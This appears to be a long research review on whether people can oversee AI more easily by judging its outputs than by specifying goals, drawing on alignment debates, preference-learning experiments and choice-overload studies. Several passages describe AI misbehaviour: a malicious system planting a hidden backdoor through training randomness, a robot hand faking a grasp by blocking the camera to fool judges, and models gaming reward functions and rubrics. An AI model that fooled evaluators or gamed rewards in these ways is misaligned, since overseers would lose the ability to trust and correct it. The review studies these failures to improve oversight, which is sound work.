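# Is judging AI-proposed options easier for people than specifying what they want?

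## The claim that judging is easier than producing or specifying

"Evaluation is easier than generation" is a principle in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to this principle, judging whether a piece of work is good takes less effort and skill than producing it. Other writers use the word "verification" instead of "evaluation". Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for such a website, but checking that it works takes little time.

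Many plans for keeping AI systems under human control assume that judging work is easier than producing it. AI systems now write code and research proposals that many of their users could not have written, and the plans assume that people can still review the results and reject what is bad. People often conflate this with a second assumption, that judging is also easier than saying in advance what one wants. Evidence on both comes from experiments with AI and from older studies of how people choose jam, dictionaries and health insurance.

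### Leike's argument

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives the principle that judging is easier than producing as one of five reasons for optimism about the plans of OpenAI, where Leike then worked. Under those plans, people would build an AI system good enough to do alignment research, let it produce most of the work, and spend their own time checking it rather than solving alignment themselves. They would discard anything they could not check rigorously.

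Leike also concluded that people can train an AI system on tasks they cannot do themselves, provided they can tell a good performance from a bad one. The system produces an answer, a person rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For tasks too hard to judge unaided, he wanted AI assistants to help the judge, an approach called recursive reward modeling. He did not expect this approach to work on harder and harder tasks without limit, but it only had to work on tasks up to the difficulty of alignment research.

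Leike supports the principle mostly with examples. Computer scientists know many formal problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find. In sport, spectators have to be able to see who is ahead, or they would not watch, while playing well has to be hard enough for the best players to stand out. Chess spectators can count the pieces, and people watching the video game StarCraft can compare the two players' armies and economies. At work, employers spend far less time appraising employees than the employees spend on their jobs. Leike argues that these appraisals must carry some information, because otherwise promotions and firings would be random and companies that skipped appraisals would outcompete the rest. His other examples are smartphones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one, and the peer review of research papers.

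These examples are weaker than they first appear. A football crowd finds judging easy because the people who wrote the rules had already specified what counts as winning. Spectator sports are also a selected group because, as Leike's own reasoning implies, a game that nobody could follow would not have found an audience. The workplace example shows that appraisals beat chance, which is a low standard, and Leike grants that companies get an imperfect signal.

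He also names exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. He also expects judging to get harder when the proposer wants to mislead. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. If the reviewer is afraid to run a suspect program, rewriting it from scratch could take less work than finding what is wrong with it.

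For alignment research, Leike thinks the examples are only suggestive. As a fallback, he argues that if such research were no easier to judge than to do, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution alone. That would be bad for everyone, but it is not a reason to think the principle is true.

By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic overall, but he had a reservation on this point. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he observes that people can still read and understand what AI systems produce, which many current methods depend on. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although his team's work on scalable oversight (methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided) concentrated on them for much of 2025. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026)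 defines a hard-to-supervise version of these tasks as ones that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It argues that such tasks could lead researchers to believe a dangerous system is safe even if no AI system were trying to sabotage the research.

### Specifying, generating and judging

The claim compares judging with two other tasks, specifying and generating. Specifying means stating in advance what one wants, whether as a rule, a score, a list of features or an instruction. Generating means producing a candidate answer, plan, text or product. Judging means assessing candidates that someone or something else has produced, and selecting means judging several and choosing one. When a theatre wants a poster, for example, the director specifies by writing a brief, a designer generates drafts, and the director judges them.

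Leike's examples compare judging with generating, but people who use an AI system have usually handed the generating over to it. They choose between writing a fuller brief and looking through more drafts, and the difficulty of drawing a poster doesn't affect that choice. The order of difficulty also changes from task to task. Anyone can state the aim of chess in a sentence, but few people can judge a quiet middlegame position, and fewer still can play it well. Jokes are easier to judge than to specify, because nobody has a usable rule for what is funny but an audience can tell within a second.

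Specifying what one wants is sometimes harder than producing or judging it. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, describes hiring a contractor who sends back a large chunk of code. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that the code does what the buyer wants, but Wentworth points out that the buyer must first express that want in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the program or more. Judging does not always avoid this difficulty, because a judge also needs some idea of what to look for. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, hoped that machines would eventually do all the intellectual labour of evaluation and leave people to express their preferences, but added that expressing preferences is itself very hard when the task is complex.

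Judging can also be easier than producing and still be too unreliable to depend on. Checking a long mathematical proof takes less invention than writing it, but *8.1 Oversight*, a textbook chapter on supervising AI, describes the checking as exhausting and prone to mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten faulty programs. If an AI system submits a thousand programs and fifty are faulty, about five faulty ones get through. That may be acceptable for a photo-sharing site and unacceptable for a power station, even though reviewing the programs took far less work than writing them would have.

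### What P and NP contribute

The formal version of the principle comes from the theory of computation. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Sudoku is the usual example. Filling in a large grid can take a lot of trial and error, but checking a completed one only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box.

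Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving the problem. Nobody has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P, but most computer scientists believe that some are not, which is written P ≠ NP. If they are right, some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

Whether P equals NP is still open, but two related questions were resolved in 2026. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, noted in October that OpenAI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially many steps. The gap between checking and finding a solution to 3-SAT is therefore smaller than many experts had assumed, though nobody has closed it. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been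 drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this statement as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and researchers have thought of it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

Fortnow (2026), in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, distinguishes the formal conjecture from the looser idea that whatever one can check efficiently one can also compute efficiently. Arguments about AI oversight draw on the looser idea, but they leave out the formal restriction that NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would therefore show only that finding a solution can be harder than checking one when checking is easy. It would leave open how often checking is easy, including for human judges.

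A worse difficulty is that most human wants, unlike a Sudoku, have no written rules. Wentworth imagines shopping for the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He could not write down a test that a fridge passes exactly when it is the best one for him, so he places the problem outside NP. A commenter on the essay corrected him, saying that choosing a fridge is not a formal problem at all, because nobody has stated the task. If Wentworth could write a scoring function for fridges, choosing one would be trivial, since he could score each fridge and take the highest. The whole difficulty in this example is specifying what he wants, and theorems about computing time do not address that.

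### Halting programs and piles of sand

Wentworth had earlier offered a counterexample to the general principle that judging is easier than producing. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever, is easy; one that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

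Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered with the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The maker can simply make a pile of twelve inches, but someone who has to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs precise instruments and a theory of what "tall" means. The task is still not hard to delegate, because the person who receives a borderline pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a client who cannot tell whether a contractor's program halts can send it back and ask for a clearer one. A delegator only has to recognise enough good submissions, not judge every possible one.

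Leike similarly argues that people should throw out code that depends on an AI system's unexplained guess that some number is prime, even when the guess is correct and the program will be slower without it.

Wentworth replied that the halting example matters most when there is an adversary, even an implicit one. An adversary looks for submissions that will fool the client, so the client never feels the doubt that would make them send the work back. He argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. Christiano thought that a meaningful chance of catching a problem was enough for delegation. He accepted that a defender must watch a whole program while an attacker needs only one weak spot. But he said that one can divide the work again, because finding a security hole is hard but confirming one that somebody else has pointed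 out is usually easy, so AI systems can do the pointing out. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

Wentworth said that the absence of such examples is weak evidence, because he would not expect to notice them if they existed. In jury trials, he said, one lawyer may expose a flaw in the other's case and the jurors still cannot tell who is right. Christiano replied that one can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and can look in fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as software, which can be tested by attacking it. He had looked at entries from a contest for deceptively written code and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone pointed them out. He then left the last word to Wentworth. Another participant argued that confirming a particular flaw exists is different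 from confirming that no flaws remain, and Christiano did not answer this point there.

In a separate thread with Christiano, Wentworth asked readers to consider all possible ten-page alignment proposals that would look good to a human judge. He expected exponentially fewer of them to also be good, because those must meet an additional, complicated condition. Christiano objected that this reasoning implies the judge's skill hardly matters until it is nearly perfect, which he found obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux, and the thread ended there. Leike, who also took part, thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably tell good proposals from bad ones, but hoped that judges with AI help could.

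Wentworth's 2024 essay reopened the dispute but did not settle it, and Christiano did not reply. Wentworth guessed that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and countered that he expects most of the goods in his own house to be worse than they need to be in ways buyers don't notice. Several commenters replied that he had changed the subject. One wrote that "verification is easier than generation" is a comparison, so hidden faults in a keyboard count against it only if building a better keyboard would be easier than noticing the faults. Wentworth then argued more narrowly that if a system has even one property that is both necessary for human survival and hard to check, that property is enough to block handing over the work.

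Christiano has the stronger argument about the halting programs, because a client who can refuse obscure programs doesn't need to be able to judge every one. But refusing them works only if the client notices the obscurity, and a clever or heavily optimised proposal may look clear when it isn't. How often that happens is an empirical question.

### Accuracy, cost and awareness of error

Christiano's advice to look where the truth eventually comes out suggests a way to test the principle. We can compare people's judgments with a ground truth, an independent measure of which option is better. Judging accuracy, written r, is the correlation between how good the options look to the judge and how good they are. At r = 1 the judge ranks them perfectly, at r = 0 the judge does no better than chance, and below zero the options that look better tend to be worse.

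Judging also takes time, money or expertise. A test drive is quick and cheap. A buyer would learn far more about the car by living with it for ten years, but that knowledge would come too late to help with the purchase.

It also matters whether people know when they might be wrong. A commenter on Wentworth's essay divided hard-to-check outputs into those that leave the reviewer unsure and faulty ones that the reviewer confidently approves. An unsure reviewer can ask for an explanation or reject the work, which takes a little time, but a confidently mistaken reviewer accepts the faulty work. Two equally accurate judges can therefore differ a great deal in how safely one can rely on them.

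All of this has to be compared with what specifying would have achieved in the same situation, because poor judging may still give a better result than a poor specification.

### A simple model of selecting

A small formula makes the comparison definite. It is a simplification made for that purpose, and none of the works named above contains it. Suppose that the quality of the available options follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. A person looks at n independent options and takes the one that seems best. The expected quality of the pick is then

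m + r × s × k(n)

where k(n) is the expected value of the highest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. The reasoning takes two steps. The best-looking of n options looks, on average, k(n) standard deviations better than the mean. But looks are only partly informative, and an option that looks one standard deviation above the mean is on average only r standard deviations above it in fact (this holds when looks and quality are jointly normal).

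The gain over taking an option at random, in units of s, comes to:

| Accuracy r | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 |

Judging options is better than specifying what you want when the expected quality of the option you pick, minus the time and effort of judging, is higher than the quality your specification would have produced, minus the time and effort of writing it.

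Suppose a person picks one of four drafts of a report, and their judgments correlate with the drafts' actual quality at r = 0.5. If quality is scored from 0 to 100, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected quality of the pick is 60 + 0.5 × 10 × 1.03, or about 65.2. A perfect judge's pick would average 70.3. If we subtract half a point for the effort of reading each draft, judging nets 63.2. Specifying requires only one draft, but we subtract one point for the effort of writing a careful instruction. It nets 62 if the instruction produces a draft worth 63, slightly less than judging, and 64 if the draft is worth 65, slightly more.

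In this model, the benefit of judging is proportional to the judge's accuracy, r, as Christiano's side of the argument would suggest, so a mediocre judge with an r of 0.5 gets half the benefit of a perfect one. But the model treats r as fixed, and Wentworth worries that r falls when the proposer searches for whatever looks good. If r drops below zero, more options make the result worse. The formula also gives an average, which is the wrong quantity when a single hidden flaw would be a disaster. People may also combine specifying and judging, since a better instruction raises m before they start selecting.

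Adding more options helps little. Going from four drafts to eight raises the expected quality from 65.2 to 67.1, but the extra reading takes away two points, so the person ends up very slightly worse off. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.69 would have raised quality by the same amount with the original four drafts.

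## The simulated backflip: comparing clips instead of writing a score

The best-known case for judging over specifying is an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Normally a person has to write the reward function, the formula that computes this number. The formula is a specification, and the program may score well on it without doing what the writer wanted. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming and blames the badly specified task, not the learning algorithm.

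In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or put into a formula. They had a person compare short video clips of the program's behaviour, and a second program learned a reward function from the person's choices.

### How the method works

The robot starts by moving at random. The system shows a person two clips of the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better one or calls a tie. If the person can't compare them, the system discards the pair.

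The second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of those numbers. If the two clips score R₁ and R₂, the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, gives the chance that the person prefers the first:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Suppose the reward model scores the first clip at 2 and the second at 1. Since e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, the predicted chance that the person chooses the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. If the person chooses the first clip, training adjusts the model only slightly. If they choose the second, it adjusts the model more, so that clips like the second score higher in future. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at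 random one time in ten, however obvious the right choice is, which lowers the prediction here to 0.71.

The robot then trains on the reward model's scores as if they came from an ordinary reward function. This saves the person a lot of time, because they judge less than 1% of what the robot does and the reward model scores the rest. Meanwhile, the person keeps comparing new clips, mostly ones for which several copies of the reward model give conflicting predictions.

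The comparisons have to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early play.

### The backflip and the games

The robot that learned the backflip, called Hopper, has a single leg. It needed about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and it learned to flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand:

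reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

A robot trained on this formula also did a backflip, but the researchers found the movement much less elegant. The formula has no term for landing upright, and it is hard to see what term would represent elegance.

This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared only one robot with one other, judged the clips themselves, and also decided which flip looked better. The hour saved is also small compared with the work of building the system. But the same system could learn other goals without a new formula. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg, and with about 1,300, a program playing the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them.

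Nobody has an independent measure of a good backflip, so the researchers tested the method's accuracy on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Contractors made most of these comparisons, taking three to five seconds for each.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Enduro, the human comparisons beat training on the game's own score with a similar algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car and the score counted only completed passes. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the programs improved but never matched training on the true score. Computer-generated comparisons that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward also fell short in these two games, so human error doesn't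 explain the gap. Human judging seems most clearly at fault in Q*bert, where the computer-generated comparisons eventually came close to the true score, but a program trained on human comparisons could not finish the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of Q*bert are confusing to watch.

The method still required some specification, because the contractors received written instructions for every task. For Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than computer-generated ones, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The original reward function also contained a bonus for standing upright, but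 that bonus was less useful. So the experiment compared a formula with a sentence or two of plain instructions plus a person's judgment. The instructions were much easier to write than the formula because the person could fill in what the instructions left out.

### How experts write reward functions

Two hours spent on one formula doesn't prove that specifying is hard in general. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to train a program that moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The program could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the goal was to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and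 thirsty or not.

Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward function that did not encode the task, so a program could maximise it without keeping itself as well fed as possible. Most functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 for being both, which they considered worst. Since the program can't eat while thirsty, the participant thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. These numbers look sensible for each situation on its own, but rewards add up over time. A program that stands next to the water collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that walks to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing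 a point per step. Under this function, the best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose their numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Most participants treated specifying as if it were judging. They decided which situations they liked, which was easy, but did not calculate what a program would do to collect the most points.

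In the study, one point for every step without hunger would have been a correct reward function, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other incentives, usually to help the program learn faster, so the study doesn't show that the goal itself was hard to state. A backflip has no such simple formula, so the grid world may understate how hard a backflip is to specify. The study also used a single artificial task with a one-hour limit.

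People who write reward functions also do a lot of judging. They write a formula, watch what the program does and change the formula. Of 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight research teams that described how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars had also used trial and error. This process did not reliably lead people to their best formula. In the grid-world study, 22 participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

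*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared specifying and judging on the same task, landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers compared the clips in 148 pairs. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees then tried to set the eight weights of a reward function by hand to match that researcher's preferences.

| Source of the reward function | Landings on the pad |
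|---|---|
| Weights set by hand (5 people) | 20% |
| Weights set by hand, with a running score of agreement with the comparisons (6 people) | 63% |
| Weights learned from the comparisons, standard method | 50% |
| Weights learned from the comparisons, new method | 70% |
| The simulator's original reward function | 100% |

The groups were small, and the difference between the two learning methods could easily be due to chance. But both the new method and the running score did significantly better than unaided tuning, even though the practitioners changed the weights 40 to 50 times on average. The good specification in the last row beat everything learned from judgments, and the weights that people set by hand fell well short of it on average.

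### What made the backflip easy to judge

A person can recognise a backflip in a clip of a second or two without special knowledge. Comparing two clips also gave more consistent answers than scoring them one at a time, since the judge could measure each clip against the other. The reward model and the training algorithm, not the person, work out how small differences add up over time, which is where the grid-world participants went wrong. Because the reward model learns from hundreds of choices, a few careless ones do little harm.

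This works only if the clip shows what matters. The original reward functions for the robotics tasks also penalised large torques, the twisting forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching a video can't see torque and so couldn't have taught the program to avoid it.

In another task from the same line of work, OpenAI's researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which made it look as if it had taken hold. The clips were short and the goal was simple, but the camera image gave people too little information about depth. Training had therefore reinforced a movement that looked right to the judges, a problem that becomes more serious as systems get better at pleasing them. The researchers could fix this case only because somebody noticed that the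 grasp was false. They added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested how well people can judge a robot's performance from video. Two of the researchers watched simulated robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. If the benchmark's own score is taken as the ground truth, the correlation between their ratings and that score estimates r, the judging accuracy. It was 0.78 for a robot arm doing jobs such as pressing buttons, 0.36 for robots assisting a patient and 0.26 for humanoid robots. In the previous section's simple model of selection, choosing the best-looking of four options would raise quality by 0.80 standard deviations for the robot arm and 0.27 for the humanoids.

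The low figures are partly due to the scores, which were themselves flawed specifications. A humanoid robot could score well on the walking task by hopping while facing backwards. In the patient tasks, one robot scored well at scratching an itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The score did not reflect the danger, and contact force is hard to see in a video.

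### Written criteria return

Leike, one of the method's inventors, recalls in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that he had thought it reasonably likely to fail. Since the 2017 results, it has spread far beyond robots. By 2022 OpenAI had used it with about 50,000 human comparisons to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. The general approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

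Specifying has also become easier, because language models can now write reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes systems in which a language model writes several reward functions and a robot trains on each. The system then keeps the one that gives the best result and has the language model improve it. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight reward functions led to 89% success and the worst to none. Reward functions produced this way typically do far better than human-written ones. The time people spent writing them therefore matters less than in 2017, but the system still needs a reliable way to tell which result is best.

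Developers of language models have gone back to writing down what they want, often in ordinary language. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a written constitution since 2023 and published a new version in January 2026. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and keeps a few firm rules for the most dangerous cases. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses, so a model now does some of the judging that people did in the backflip experiment. Anthropic says the constitution now plays a more central part in training.

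Other developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, often written for one question. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) still calls RLHF the dominant approach but describes a fast-growing set of rubric methods. Its main criticism of ordinary RLHF is that people can't tell from a single number why one answer scored higher than another, whereas they can read and edit a rubric. The survey covers published methods, so it doesn't show how much commercial developers rely on rubrics in training.

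*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that models trained with rubrics, or checklists, did better than models trained on an AI judge's single overall rating. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains from a modest number of rubrics written by experts. But *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the cost of writing rubrics by hand is prohibitive in medicine, and uses a model to write them instead.

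Rubrics can also fail in much the same way as the grid-world reward functions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model on medical rubrics and raised its score on that kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of these was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

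The weighted sum was a large part of the problem. In a test on answers from the untrained model, naming one more medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, and gave each group a condition that could cancel the credit. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

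Two AI judges compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Both preferred the model that hadn't been trained on rubrics, one in about two thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all. The comparisons revealed a decline that had earned higher scores under the detailed specification. But for creative and other writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on rubrics, so whether the training made answers worse depends on the subject. AI judges also scored the answers against the physicians' criteria, and clinicians did not check the answers in the study.

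Some newer methods use people's comparisons to produce written criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for research reports and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from pairs in which the preferred option is known, has a model write criteria that would explain the choice, and revises or discards any rubric that doesn't lead to the same choice when applied.

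## The jam stall: how the number of options affects the choice

The people who trained the backflip robot compared two clips at a time. An AI system can produce twenty drafts of a letter almost as easily as two, so a person who relies on judging also has to decide how many to look at. In the simple model of selecting, more options always help as long as the judge stays equally accurate and looking takes no time or effort. But a famous experiment with jam suggested that people may do worse when they have more options.

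The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale Californian grocery store, with either 6 or 24 exotic jams on it. Shoppers who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The larger display drew 60% of passers-by, and the smaller one drew 40%. But 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display bought a jar, compared with only 3% at the larger one. That makes 12 buyers per hundred passers-by for the small display and about 2 for the large one.

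In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from 6 or from 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their satisfaction with the chocolate at 5.5 out of 7, against 6.3 in the other group. When the researchers offered to pay them in chocolates or in money, 12% took the chocolates, against 48% of those who had seen only six. Iyengar and Lepper also let students write an essay on one of 6 or one of 30 topics. As Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, recount, 74% of the students with the short list handed in an essay and 60% of those with the long list, and the essays from the short list were better. (Their review adds that people who bought from the six jams were happier with their purchase, but the jam experiment did not measure this.)

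Psychologists call it choice overload when having more options leads people to choose worse, feel less satisfied with their choice, or not choose at all. The idea is surprising because people can ignore any option they don't want, and standard economic theory implies that adding options can't make anyone worse off.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and the size of the display made almost no difference. Two attempts to repeat the chocolate experiment, one with chocolates and one with jelly beans, also failed to reproduce the original result. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, then pooled all the randomised experiments they could find, a total of 63 conditions and 5,036 participants. They measured each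 effect as the difference, in standard deviations, between the two groups. A positive number meant choice overload, and a negative number meant people did better with more options.

The original jam experiment had an effect of 0.77, which is large. The average effect across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The results varied far more than chance would explain, but much of that variation came from a few extreme studies. The largest effects in each direction came from conditions with only 18 and 21 people. Scheibehenne and colleagues also had to enter zero for seven results that were reported only as "no significant difference", which may have pulled the average slightly towards zero.

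Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 observations from 7,202 participants and reached a different conclusion. They found that larger sets caused significant choice overload overall once they accounted for four moderators, which are conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect.

The two teams used different studies. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, the 2015 analysis drew on 21 published articles, while 16 of the 29 papers behind the 2010 analysis were unpublished. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that published experiments showed more overload than unpublished ones, by 0.27 standard deviations. Journals may have preferred the striking finding of overload, in which case an analysis of published articles would exaggerate the effect.

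They also asked different questions. Scheibehenne and colleagues asked about the average effect, which can hide opposite effects in different groups. In one of Chernev's experiments, from 2003, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The larger set caused overload among people with no ideal chocolate in mind (an effect of 0.72), but people who had an ideal in mind did better with the larger set (−0.36). The average of the two effects is 0.18.

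The 2010 analysis also found that people with expertise or clear preferences did better with more options, so the two teams partly agree. Together, their results suggest that a long list can be harmful, but only in some conditions. They don't show how often those conditions arise outside experiments.

### When long lists cause trouble

The chocolate experiment is an example of uncertainty about one's preferences, one of Chernev and colleagues' four moderators. A person who knows they want dark chocolate with nuts can search 16 chocolates for it, but someone without such an idea has to work out what they like while comparing all of them. Specifying what one wants, even roughly, can therefore make judging easier.

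The difficulty of the task also matters, including how much information people must take in and how much time they have. In an experiment with pencils, going from 6 to 30 options did no harm when people saw one attribute of each pencil. When they saw six attributes, the larger set made them much less satisfied, with an effect of 0.81. In another experiment, 30 chocolates caused overload when people had to hurry but not when they could take their time, although each of these groups had only 21 people.

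The complexity of the set depends on how the options compare. Choosing from a long list is easy if one option is clearly best, but hard if one camera has a better zoom, another is waterproof and a third has a longer battery life, because every choice then means giving something up. Misuraca and colleagues describe research in which adding attractive options made people more likely to put off the decision, while adding unattractive ones made them less likely to.

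The last moderator is the decision goal, for example whether people want to buy or only to look around. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, explain that browsers don't get the benefit of finding the right product, but they escape the pressure of deciding. The jam stall fits this explanation, since the large display attracted more people to look, but fewer of them bought.

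Someone who has to pick one of 24 AI-written research plans may face all of these difficulties at once, because the plans are unfamiliar, differ in many ways and have different strengths. This choice is usually harder than choosing a jam.

### Later analyses and experiments

McShane and Böckenholt (2018), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, reanalysed the evidence with a statistical method designed for the complicated structure of psychological data. They found strong evidence of choice overload and examined the same four moderators.

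Zhang and Xu argue that the experiments contradict each other because satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, and the peak differs between situations. If a hurried beginner is most satisfied with 10 options and an expert with 40, an experiment that compares 6 options with 24 will find overload in the beginner but greater satisfaction with 24 in the expert. Most experiments compare only two sizes, so they can't show where the peak is. Zhang and Xu showed mathematically and with simulations that if satisfaction only rose or only fell as options were added, the published results would be unlikely to contradict each other in the way they do.

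Their theory could also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no such curve when they plotted the effects against the size of the larger set. If the peak is at a different set size in each experiment, pooling the experiments flattens the curve. But Zhang and Xu relied on existing experiments, so their method can't by itself correct for results that were never published.

Results from recent experiments are still mixed. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) found in *Let Me Think About It* that offering more charities increased donations and improved the donors' experience. They describe the problem as choice deprivation, the opposite of overload. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025) offered people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises. Those offered 4 or 16 were more likely to try one and more satisfied with their decision than those offered only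 one. This shows that people like to have a choice, but a comparison with a single option is weak evidence on whether 16 are too many.

However, *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (2026), which used brain and eye-movement measurements, found that overload persisted when the researchers reduced the mental effort of choosing. If that holds more widely, making each option easier to read may not be enough to make a long list manageable.

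### Satisfaction and accuracy

Most of these studies measure whether people choose anything, how satisfied they are and whether they regret it. For overseeing an AI system, it matters more whether people pick the best option. The jam experiment can't show this because it has no independent measure of which jam is best for a given shopper. The essay experiment comes closer because it included ratings of essay quality, but a student may write a poor essay on a good topic.

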